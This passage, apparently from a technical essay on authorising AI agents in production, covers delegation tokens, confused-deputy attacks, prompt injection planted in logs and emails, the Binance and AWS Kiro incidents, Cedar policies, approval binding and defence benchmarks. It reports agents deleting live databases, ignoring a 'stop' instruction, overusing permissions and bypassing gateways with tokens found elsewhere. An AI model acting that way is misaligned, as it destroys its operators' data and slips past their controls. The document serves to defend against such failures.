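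Another is authority that the agent acquires as it works. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) examines what should happen when a permitted call returns a resource that nobody had considered when granting permissions. For example, a permitted call to create a temporary server might give the repair agent an administrator's key to that server. The intersection rule covers the original permissions that the agent passes down, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent may use the new key.

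The remaining weakness is that an agent may be able to reach more authority than it was granted. The log reader's token may only permit reading one log, but if the log reader runs on the same machine as the repair agent and can read the repair agent's files, it may be able to obtain that agent's token. The formula would then still describe G correctly, but not R.

Token formats can enforce the reduction in authority. In Biscuit, an open format, a token is a series of signed blocks. The repair agent can add a block with further restrictions, such as "read only", and pass the result to the log reader without contacting the authorisation server. The log reader can add more restrictions, but if it removes one, the signatures no longer match and the receiving service rejects the token. The restrictions hold only if the log reader never receives the wider token.

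### The confused deputy and text from strangers

A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority for their own ends. Hardy introduced the term in 1988 to describe a compiler at Tymshare that overwrote billing data, which he attributed to the compiler having authority from both the user and the system. The compiler could not specify whose permission it meant to use when it opened a file, so it could use the system's permission to write to a file the user had named. Hardy's remedy was to require the user to give the compiler a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no such capability to give.

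Delegation tokens prevent this problem in a similar way. If the trainee asks the repair agent to restart the database, the token names the trainee, and the database service refuses because the restart is not among the permissions that the trainee and the agent share.

Planted log text is harder to deal with. Hardy's compiler received the file name from a known user, but a stranger who types an instruction into the shop's search box has no account. If the repair agent later obeys that instruction, no token names the stranger, and the stranger has no permissions to include in the intersection. The deployment system receives a request from the repair agent acting for Dana and checks it against the permissions of Dana, the agent and the task, all of which may allow a rollback of the checkout service. The agent has mistaken the stranger's text for part of Dana's request, and no identity system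 can correct that, because the mistake happens before the agent sends its request to the deployment system.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini et al., 2025) showed that such attacks work against agents that diagnose and repair faults using telemetry, the logs and measurements that a running system produces. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the attackers sent an application crafted requests that left misleading entries in its telemetry, and these entries led the agents to compromise the systems they were supposed to repair.

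The study's defence uses knowledge of how telemetry records are laid out to clean them before the agent reads them. This suits logs well because the shop's own software writes most of each entry, such as the time, the service and the error code, and only certain fields contain a visitor's words. A program can remove or replace those fields and leave the rest alone. In the experiment, this blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance. In practice, when a visitor's input caused the fault, as when a malformed search crashes the search service, the cleaning may remove the clue.

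Splitting the work between agents gives only partial protection against planted text. The log reader in the example cannot roll anything back, so a planted sentence that fools it causes no direct harm. But its summary for the repair agent may repeat a planted claim, such as that the last release is corrupt, and the repair agent can act on it. Muruaga therefore treats messages from sub-agents as untrusted, along with web pages and tool outputs, and lets none of them confer authority. The narrower token does limit what a fooled log reader can do with its own credential, and the shop could also restrict its reply to a time and an error code.

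### Binance's hijacked AI tool

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's internal AI tools. Muncaster (2026) quotes from the company's investigation in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. In September, a software engineer had a job interview with a fictitious employer and downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code. On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer to access the AI tool, which they then used to compromise the machines of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. One of the machines held a token for deploying containers, packaged programs that run on a company's servers. On October 29, the attackers logged on to the other machine, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran the script that started the theft.

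Binance has rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. In its published findings, Binance does not explain what permissions the tool had or how it gave the attackers a way into the two machines, so it is unclear whether the tool was a confused deputy. If the tool had its own permission to run commands on employees' computers and used it for anyone who was signed in, then it was a confused deputy, and checking the engineer's own permissions might have stopped the attack. If the tool used permissions the engineer already had, it only made the attack more convenient.

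Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the only new element was the victim's AI tool. The other steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. He seems right about those steps. How new the AI part was depends on the missing details, because attackers have long used companies' remote-administration software to move between computers. If the AI tool just passed on a command, it would be a new way to exploit a familiar weakness. It would be more serious if the tool worked out how to reach the wallet engineers on its own.

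The last stage of the theft resembles a confused deputy problem, though no AI was involved. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. Its initial investigation suggested that the attackers gained access to a service container and submitted withdrawals from there. If so, they did not need to steal the keys, because a system with the authority to move the money accepted their requests. The deployment token also worked from a colleague's computer after the attackers copied it. A credential tied to a key inside the original machine would have prevented this.

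### The Kiro outage and the "any tool" argument

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026). In February 2026, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter who attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's account of that report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human error.

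Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It wrote that a role had been misconfigured and that the same issue could arise with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Engadget quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon's published reply does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the press also reported that someone had too much access, so the two sides differ mainly over what to call the cause. Each account has an obvious weakness, since the Financial Times relied on unnamed employees and Amazon sells Kiro.

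Amazon's defence amounts to this argument:

1. A misconfigured role allowed the deletion.
2. Any tool or person with that role could have made the same deletion.
3. If something else could have caused an outcome, then whatever did bring it about was not the cause.
4. So AI was not the cause.

Both sides accept the first premise. The second is true if "could" refers to permissions, because AWS checks the role regardless of what kind of program is using it. It is much less convincing as a claim about what would have happened. An ordinary deployment script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that step into it, and an engineer making a limited change would probably have chosen something less drastic. The Verge's writer makes a similar guess about engineers. An agent chooses its own steps, so it is more likely to use a permission that nobody had thought about.

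The argument fails at the third premise. Another actor with the same role could have caused the outage, but that does not rule out Kiro's decision to delete as a cause. As reported, the outage required both that decision and the overly broad role. The deletion would have failed without the role, which might have gone unnoticed for months had Kiro not decided to delete.

Amazon has a stronger case about the remedy, since correcting the role prevents the deletion whatever the agent chooses. Amazon's added safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which applies whether or not AI is involved. But if an agent uses leftover permissions more readily than a person does, an engineer's years of using a role without trouble are weak evidence that the engineer's agent should have the same role. That is a reason to give the agent its own, narrower role, with its operator's permissions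 as the upper limit.

At a software conference in November, Amanda Walker, a senior director of engineering at Google, also compared agents to staff. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that Walker presented agents as an insider-risk problem at machine speed. Companies already plan for employees with valid access who make mistakes or turn against them, and after an incident they do not usually dismiss the employee's involvement as a coincidence.

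### Identity standards in late 2026

The parts needed for delegation within one company already exist. SPIFFE can identify the agent, and token exchange can produce a token that names both the agent and the user. The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth-based authorisation, as *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* notes, so an MCP server can receive a token with limited permissions instead of a permanent key. Cloud providers have long offered accounts for programs, and some now have products specifically for agents, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Amazon's AgentCore Identity.

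Standards for chains of agents are less advanced. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with an explicit delegation chain that a recipient could verify cryptographically. The nested `act` fields of RFC 8693 do not fill this gap, because the authorisation server writes them without a signature from each party that delegated. This matters little when one company runs the server and every agent, but more when the shop's agent calls a supplier's agent, because the supplier must then decide whether to trust a server it does not control.

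Several proposals address the problem. An IETF draft called AIMS was still at an early stage when *AI Identity* appeared. IETF drafts are working documents that anyone may submit, and they expire after six months unless updated. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes an extension to OpenID Connect, the sign-in layer built on OAuth. It would require every delegation to reduce the permissions and every recipient to validate the entire chain, making the intersection rule a condition of compliance rather than just good practice. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper seeking comments on a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to software agents. Such a project can produce guidance, but it does not create a new token format or require anyone to use one.

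Better formats will also not settle how much permission a token should carry. The abstract of *When Software Becomes a User* (2026), a keynote that Nancy Wang of the password-management company 1Password is due to give at QCon AI in mid-December, says teams choose between two bad options: giving the agent a permanent account and hoping for the best, or restricting it until it cannot finish its task. The choice is especially hard during an outage, because nobody knows at the start which service is broken. The shop could let the repair agent begin with permission to read logs and exchange its token for a rollback permission once it has a diagnosis. The authorisation server would then need a rule for when to allow the exchange, and the agent's own diagnosis is a weak basis for that rule because it may have come from a planted log line.

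## Limiting what an agent may do in production

Least privilege means granting an agent only the permissions that its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Excess permissions increase the harm that a mistake or a planted instruction can cause, but if the owner grants too few, the agent can't do everything the task requires.

Permissions are more often too broad than too narrow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. The paper's own example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools.

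Agents also tend to use permissions they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models by giving them a choice of tools that could all complete the task but carried different levels of risk. Parkinson and colleagues report that across 544 scenarios, six of the eleven picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

### Roles, attributes and capabilities

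A role is a named set of permissions, such as GitHub's Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. People can review roles easily because there are only a few, but each role is designed for a job and can grant more than a single task needs. An "operator" role that lets the repair agent restart the checkout service will usually let it restart every other service too.

Attribute-based rules are more exact because they allow or deny an action based on facts about the caller, the request and the circumstances. An example is "the repair agent may restart a service if that service is checkout".

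Hardy proposed capabilities for the Tymshare compiler. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives permission to whoever holds it, so the system doesn't look up who the caller is.

| | What the system checks | The repair agent's permission | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Which roles the caller has | "Operator" | Covers services the task doesn't involve |
| Attribute-based rule | Facts about the caller and the call | Restart, if the service is checkout | Depends on the facts being true |
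| Capability | Whether the caller holds the right token | A token for restarting checkout | A stolen token may work for the thief |

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a system for agents built entirely on capabilities. seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, with machine-checked proofs that its code matches its specification. It therefore comes much closer than ordinary kernels to meeting Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment. The kernel keeps the capabilities in memory that no program can access, so an agent can't steal or forge one.

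Alhindi describes a team of agents that pays suppliers' invoices. The bank tool has one channel for approving a payment and another for making it. Different agents hold the capabilities for the two channels, so neither can pay anyone alone. With each call, the kernel also gives the tool a number that identifies the calling agent and that the agent cannot change. However, the proofs apply only to certain configurations, which do not include Alhindi's prototype, a debug build on emulated hardware.

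### One tool call through a gateway

Most companies run their agents on ordinary operating systems and put the check in a tool gateway, a server that sits between an agent and its tools. When the repair agent restarts the checkout service, the call could pass through a gateway like this:

1. The agent's program asks which tools exist. The gateway leaves out any tool that the policy would refuse in every case.
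2. The model requests a restart of the checkout service, and the agent's program sends the request along with an access token.
3. The gateway verifies the token and reads the caller's identity from it. It also notes the tool's name and the arguments, here the service "checkout".
4. A policy engine compares these facts with the policy and answers allow or deny.
5. If the answer is allow, the gateway obtains a credential for the cloud provider that lasts a few minutes and adds it to the outgoing request.
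6. The cloud provider checks the credential and restarts the service.
7. The gateway removes any secrets from the reply and returns the rest to the agent.

Amazon's AgentCore Gateway works this way up to the policy decision, according to AWS's *Policy Overview*. AWS made the policy feature generally available on March 3, 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

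Credential brokering means supplying a secret on the agent's behalf so that the agent never holds it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version for sandboxed agents. The agent sees only a placeholder, `proxy-managed`, and a proxy on the host machine inserts the real credential into each outgoing request. The Permit MCP Gateway also removes the credential from the response, according to *Outbound Credentials*. Anthropic suggests this kind of proxy for high-security uses of its coding agent.

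An agent cannot leak or copy a credential it never had, but it can still misuse the credential through the gateway, so brokering does not replace the policy check. The gateway also controls only the traffic that goes through it, so an agent that finds a working token elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did, can bypass the gateway. Because the gateway can obtain credentials for every tool, an attacker who breaks into it gains far more than one who takes over a single agent.

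### A policy for the repair agent

AgentCore policies use Cedar, an open-source permissions language that AWS developed. The policy below is for a gateway with two tools, one that restarts services and one that changes the database's schema (its layout of tables and columns).

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Ops__restart_service",
  resource
)
when {
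  context.input.service == "checkout" &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "repair-agent"
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Database__change_schema",
  resource
);
```

The first rule lets the repair agent restart the checkout service, and the second blocks schema changes for everyone who uses this gateway. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does, and denies all other requests.

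| Request from the repair agent | Matching rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the checkout service | `permit` | Allow |
| Restart the payments service | None | Deny |
| Drop a column from the orders table | `forbid` | Deny |

The gateway would refuse the third request even without the `forbid` rule. But if a colleague later added a broad rule, such as one that lets the operations team's accounts use every database tool, the `forbid` rule would still block the request.

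The policy checks only which tool the agent calls and with what arguments. If the checkout service applies pending schema changes whenever it starts, the permitted restart can therefore change the schema. To prevent this, the shop has to remove the right to alter tables from the database account that the checkout service uses.

A rule can also fail because it relies on facts the model controls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes information from the caller's token, which the model cannot alter, from the arguments, which the model writes. A rule that allowed rollbacks "if `minutes_since_release` is under 60" would offer no protection if that number were an argument, because the model could supply 10 regardless of the real value. The deployment system has the real release time, so it is a better place for that check. Cedar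 also does not store earlier requests, so a limit of three restarts an hour needs a counter elsewhere, such as in the restart tool.

### The wiped database of July 2026

Test and production environments are separate when each has its own data, accounts and credentials, and production rejects every credential from the test side. Agents have caused damage where people relied on instructions instead of this separation. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that a Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

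A year later, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal web project within ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates this to July 28, 2026. One report listed there says early August, but that can't be right, because Antipov (2026) described the case on July 30 in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

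According to Antipov, the developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and repair the schema on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing schema changes. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all past changes in a "shadow database", a disposable database that Prisma wipes without confirmation at the start of each run. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing schemas, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated set of changes. Users, reviews and nearly 130 other records disappeared, and two tables were not recreated at all because the outdated set didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

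According to Antipov's headline, the agent confused the live environment with a test one. The command has the live database's address in the field for a disposable database, but this doesn't establish whether the model mistook the live database for a test copy or misunderstood what the field was for. The accounts of the incident also trace back to a single developer's posts, although these are consistent with Prisma's description of how its tool behaves.

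That description comes from Madden's (2026) post on Prisma's own blog, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Madden calls such cases tool failures and presents Prisma 8, a new version with no shadow database. Prisma has an obvious interest in this interpretation, but the new version does prevent this particular failure. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a process with production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

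A list of banned commands might well have missed this one, because the name `diff` suggests that it only reads data. A read-only database account would have stopped it, because the database would have rejected the attempt to drop the tables, whatever the command was called.

### Separate identities for reading and writing

The online shop can apply this by giving the repair agent a read-only identity in production and making every change through a separate one. The agent drafts schema changes on a test copy, where a mixed-up address can destroy only test data. A deployment program with its own write account then applies the reviewed change to production. Madden announced a similar Prisma service that tries a change on a duplicate of the production database and takes a backup before changing the real one. An agent with read-only access can still leak whatever it can read, so the shop should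 also limit which tables the account covers.

The repair agent can't hand everything over to a deployment program, because its job is to restart services at night. For work like this, the shop can grant access for one task and let it expire. Parkinson and colleagues propose a general scheme called elastic least privilege. The agent always has a small *baseline* of permissions, and the owner sets an *envelope*, the most the agent may ever hold. The agent receives permissions outside the baseline but within the envelope on a *lease*, which ends after a fixed time or when the agent gives it up. The repair agent's baseline might be reading the checkout logs, and its envelope might add restarts and rollbacks of the checkout service, leased for ten minutes at a time.

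This partly solves the problem of an agent that asks for more access because of a planted log line. The agent might still get a lease to roll back the checkout service based on a false diagnosis, but it could not get access to anything outside the envelope. Lease expiry mainly protects against leftover permissions and stolen credentials. It would have done little for the developer whose database was wiped in the first ten minutes of the session.

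### How much policy enforcement helps, and what it costs

To check for both ways of getting G wrong, one can measure how often attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent still completes. AgentDojo, the collection of prompt-injection tests that Muruaga used, measures both. It gives an agent tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data that the tools return.

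*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a program that checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the task unfolds. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which may trick the model into proposing permission to send email as well.

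Progent handles such proposals with a test on sets. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that decides questions in formal logic, determines whether an update expands what the agent may do. It uses only the rules, so planted text cannot influence the answer. Expansions need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed it.

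In their main test, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves everything, and attack success still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The set test blocks nothing when approval is automatic, so this result reflects how well the model wrote the policies. The first policy, without updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

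Two experiments from 2026 used fixed permissions. Alhindi limited each agent to the functions used in AgentDojo's reference solution for that agent's task. *aiAuthZ* tested a gateway that allows payments only to known payees.

| Defence | Tests | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | All of AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
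| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | ASB, a second benchmark | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| seL4 capabilities (Alhindi) | Banking and Slack | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |
| Payee list (*aiAuthZ*) | 20 banking cases | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |

The rows differ in models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Alhindi describes the ten-point loss of useful work as not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real loss of that size. Some tasks failed because the model could see every function and tried one that the kernel blocked. Hiding forbidden tools, as AgentCore does, might avoid part of that loss.

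Much of the benefit seems to come from taking tools away. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed a defence in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. With this defence, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of cases, and agents completed 69.7% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without any defence. Shi and colleagues found that the same kind of filter let more attacks through than Progent and reduced useful work more, because it can only allow or remove a whole tool, regardless of the arguments in each call.

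Checking the arguments of each tool call can stop some of the attacks that remain. In Alhindi's test, every attack that got through used only functions the user's task needed, and about half called `send_money` with the attacker as the recipient. A list of known payees blocks those payments, but the list in *aiAuthZ* also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls, let no malicious call through on the banking and Slack tests, as AgentDojo defines an attack. Outside that definition, planted instructions still diverted some payments to payees the user already had, and nine runs on the office tasks carried out deletions the attacker had ordered.

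Both of the models in *aiAuthZ*, from 2026, resisted the attack without any defence, so the gateway only reduced the useful work they did. Newer models still seem to need such policies, because results on tools like the repair agent's are much worse. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, connected four models, including GPT-5, to 122 real tools for cloud servers, databases and personal data. Their planted requests, each given a plausible reason, succeeded 84.8% of the time. Careful wording of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues tested no defences, so their figure shows how badly operations agents need limits, but not how well a policy would protect them.

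### Permissions that nobody can list in advance

A missing permission discovered during an outage can delay the repair, and no one can predict every action that a future repair will need. This difficulty also affects the evidence, because Alhindi took each agent's permissions from the benchmark's own solution to the task. Alhindi warns that someone choosing permissions beforehand would probably grant more and let more attacks through.

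A team can test a new rule on an agent's live traffic before enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that counts the requests the rule would have decided differently, without affecting them. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. But for a repair agent, three quiet weeks of traffic contain none of the unusual calls that a serious outage requires, so the team would learn more by replaying past incidents in staging.

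Leases work better because the agent can request a permission when it needs one, but someone other than the agent still has to decide whether to grant it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three models told to seek approval before dangerous operations still permitted 78.1% of those operations.

The objection holds for exact lists, since a fixed G will rarely equal N, but it is much weaker against an upper limit. Even without knowing which service will fail next month, the shop knows that repairing the checkout page never requires deleting the customer database.

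### Policies written by a model

Few people write Cedar fluently, so AWS and others let customers describe a rule in English and have a model translate it. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) measured how well this works in Rego, a similar language. From a single prompt, the model got 15.3% of 372 policies right. A pipeline that extracted the parts of each rule, checked them against a list of valid terms and ran tests raised this to 50.3%. To count as right, a policy also had to pass a style checker, so many of the failures were not dangerous.

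With the single prompt, 62.5% of the rules meant to prohibit something were wrong, often because the model set a default of "no" and never wrote the prohibition. In other cases it dropped a condition or widened the subject, so that a permission for "the assigned nurse" became one for every nurse. The same error in the shop's policy could turn "restart the service named in the alert" into "restart any service". The pipeline still got one prohibition in eight wrong, although the paper elsewhere says its safeguards removed these failures completely.

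Such errors are hard to notice because the policies run normally. *Reparo* (2026) generated policies from the contents of software projects, and after automatic repairs 99–100% of them were valid. Yet the Cedar policies gave the expected decision for only 82.0–86.5% of test requests. Another model had generated the expected decisions, so some mismatches may be errors in the tests.

AWS analyses each policy mathematically before it takes effect. The analysis flags rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contradict one another, and it can compare an old version with a new one. In AWS's example, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount, which the old rule would have refused. The analysis marks the new version as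 more permissive, even though its longer exception looks stricter.

The analysis cannot compare a policy with what the owner intended. AWS's page on Cedar says refunds must be "$500 or less", but its code allows only amounts below 500. Both rules are sensible, so the analysis has nothing to flag, but a test request for exactly $500 would reveal the difference. The repair agent's policy is short and rarely changes, so engineers can read it and run such tests after each change. This is much harder for a personal assistant that needs a new policy for every request.

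### Harmless permissions that combine

Reading logs and restarting a service are each fairly harmless, but an agent that can do both could restart a service because of text a stranger put in a log. Meta's Rule of Two, a rule of thumb for such combinations, allows an agent no more than two of three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the power to change things or send information out. The repair agent has all three if its logs contain visitors' searches and customers' details. A Cedar policy can't detect this combination because it evaluates each request separately.

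Dividing the work between agents can hide the problem. In Alhindi's invoice team, every agent obeys the Rule of Two, but the agents pass text to one another. Alhindi graphed every route that text can take and found that four of the five agents could make changes and could be reached by both untrusted text and private data. To test this on the running system, Alhindi sent the team an email containing a genuine invoice and a planted note that asked for a change to the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and that agent changed the account seven times. No money was lost, but the next payment would have gone to the attacker.

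Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a small program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the note never reached an agent.

Parkinson and colleagues would enforce the rule while the agent works. Their scheme records every property that a session has acquired, and keeps it on record after the lease ends, because the agent may still remember what it read. The price of a new permission rises by a factor of

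s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session would then have. With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. With two, s is 3. A third would make the price infinite, so the system refuses the request outright.

Both methods depend on someone recognising dangerous combinations first. Of the 18 attacks that got past Muruaga's system on AgentDojo, four succeeded because the list of forbidden pairs was missing an entry. The Rule of Two doesn't need a list of tool pairs, but someone still has to label each tool correctly, and an engineer may not think of a log file as untrusted input.

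The shop could copy Alhindi's remedy and pass the repair agent only the service name, time and error code from each log entry. But when a visitor's input caused the crash, the agent may need the raw text, and the shop then has to remove one of the other two properties. It can keep customers' details out of the agent's reach, or let the agent propose a restart and leave the decision to someone else.

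## Human approval, undo and revocation

Approval comes before an action, as when the repair agent proposes a restart and someone else decides whether it goes ahead. Undo repairs an action's effects afterwards, and revocation withdraws the agent's authority so that it can take no further actions. Having one of these controls doesn't provide the others, although people often group them together as "human oversight". A company can approve every rollback and still have no working backup. Revoking an agent's token seconds after the agent emails a customer list to a stranger doesn't recall the email.

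An approval step limits an agent only if the agent cannot act without it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when told to. Both instructions were only text for the model to read, with nothing outside the model to enforce them.

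### Binding an approval to one action

Suppose the repair agent asks Dana, the engineer on call, to approve a rollback of the checkout service from release 412 to release 411. Dana approves at 2:46, and the agent sends its command at 2:58. By then a colleague may have published release 413 with a fix, or the agent may send a different command from the one Dana saw. Dana agreed to neither, so the shop has to tie the approval to an exact command, target and time:

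1. The gateway writes the description that Dana reads, using the operation, target and arguments in the request itself. It doesn't use the agent's own summary.
2. When Dana approves, the gateway stores a cryptographic fingerprint of those values. It adds Dana's name, an expiry time five minutes away and the condition that release 412 is still live.
3. When the agent submits the rollback, the deployment system compares the request with the fingerprint and checks the time and the condition.
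4. If everything matches, the system runs the command and marks the approval as used. Otherwise it refuses, and the agent has to ask again.

If the command runs a script, the fingerprint must cover the script's contents too. Otherwise the agent could edit the script after Dana approved the command.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate websites. A malicious page can show a harmless recipient while the user approves a payment, then substitute another as the browser submits the form. A check that runs only before the click misses the substitution. The paper's system records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the outgoing request, and aborts the payment if they differ.

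Products on sale have had similar flaws. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent then did, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes. When nothing alerted them, all five models mostly finished the task with unauthorised effects, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. Services that checked the agent's authority at the moment it acted refused those effects.

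Measures on the agent's side seem to help less. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), one combination of rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools reduced the share of runs with flaws caused by outdated checks only from 12% to 8%.

A binding can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has read that a data snapshot is validated and ready for use. An audit note or a failed validation would change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation would make it unsafe to use. A rule that rejects every new version stops the agent in both cases, while a rule that checks the validation result stops it only if validation has failed. Similarly, "release 412 is still live" is a better condition for Dana's approval than "nothing has changed since 2:46",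 which would produce many needless prompts.

### How carefully people review requests

Binding ensures that the approved action is the one that runs, but Dana may have approved it without reading it. The largest set of figures on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without reading.

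Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no data of their own at stake, so an engineer guarding a shop's database would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The decline over a session is also hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

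Yan's independent experiment gives a less bleak figure. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope ones. Their job was easier than that of an engineer reviewing shell commands all day, because the sessions were short, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused.

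Another 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and later approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. As a group, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed each action individually. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and Yan found no sign that it made people stricter when they later decided.

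Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found similar habits among software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% that they approve by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought clicking every ten seconds defeated the agent's purpose of saving time.

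In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices and 43% among those who did not. This second gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might hear about more incidents.

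### Approval by a classifier

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans have started in Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because people can review and reverse those later.
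2. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model reasons about the same information at more length and makes the final decision.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

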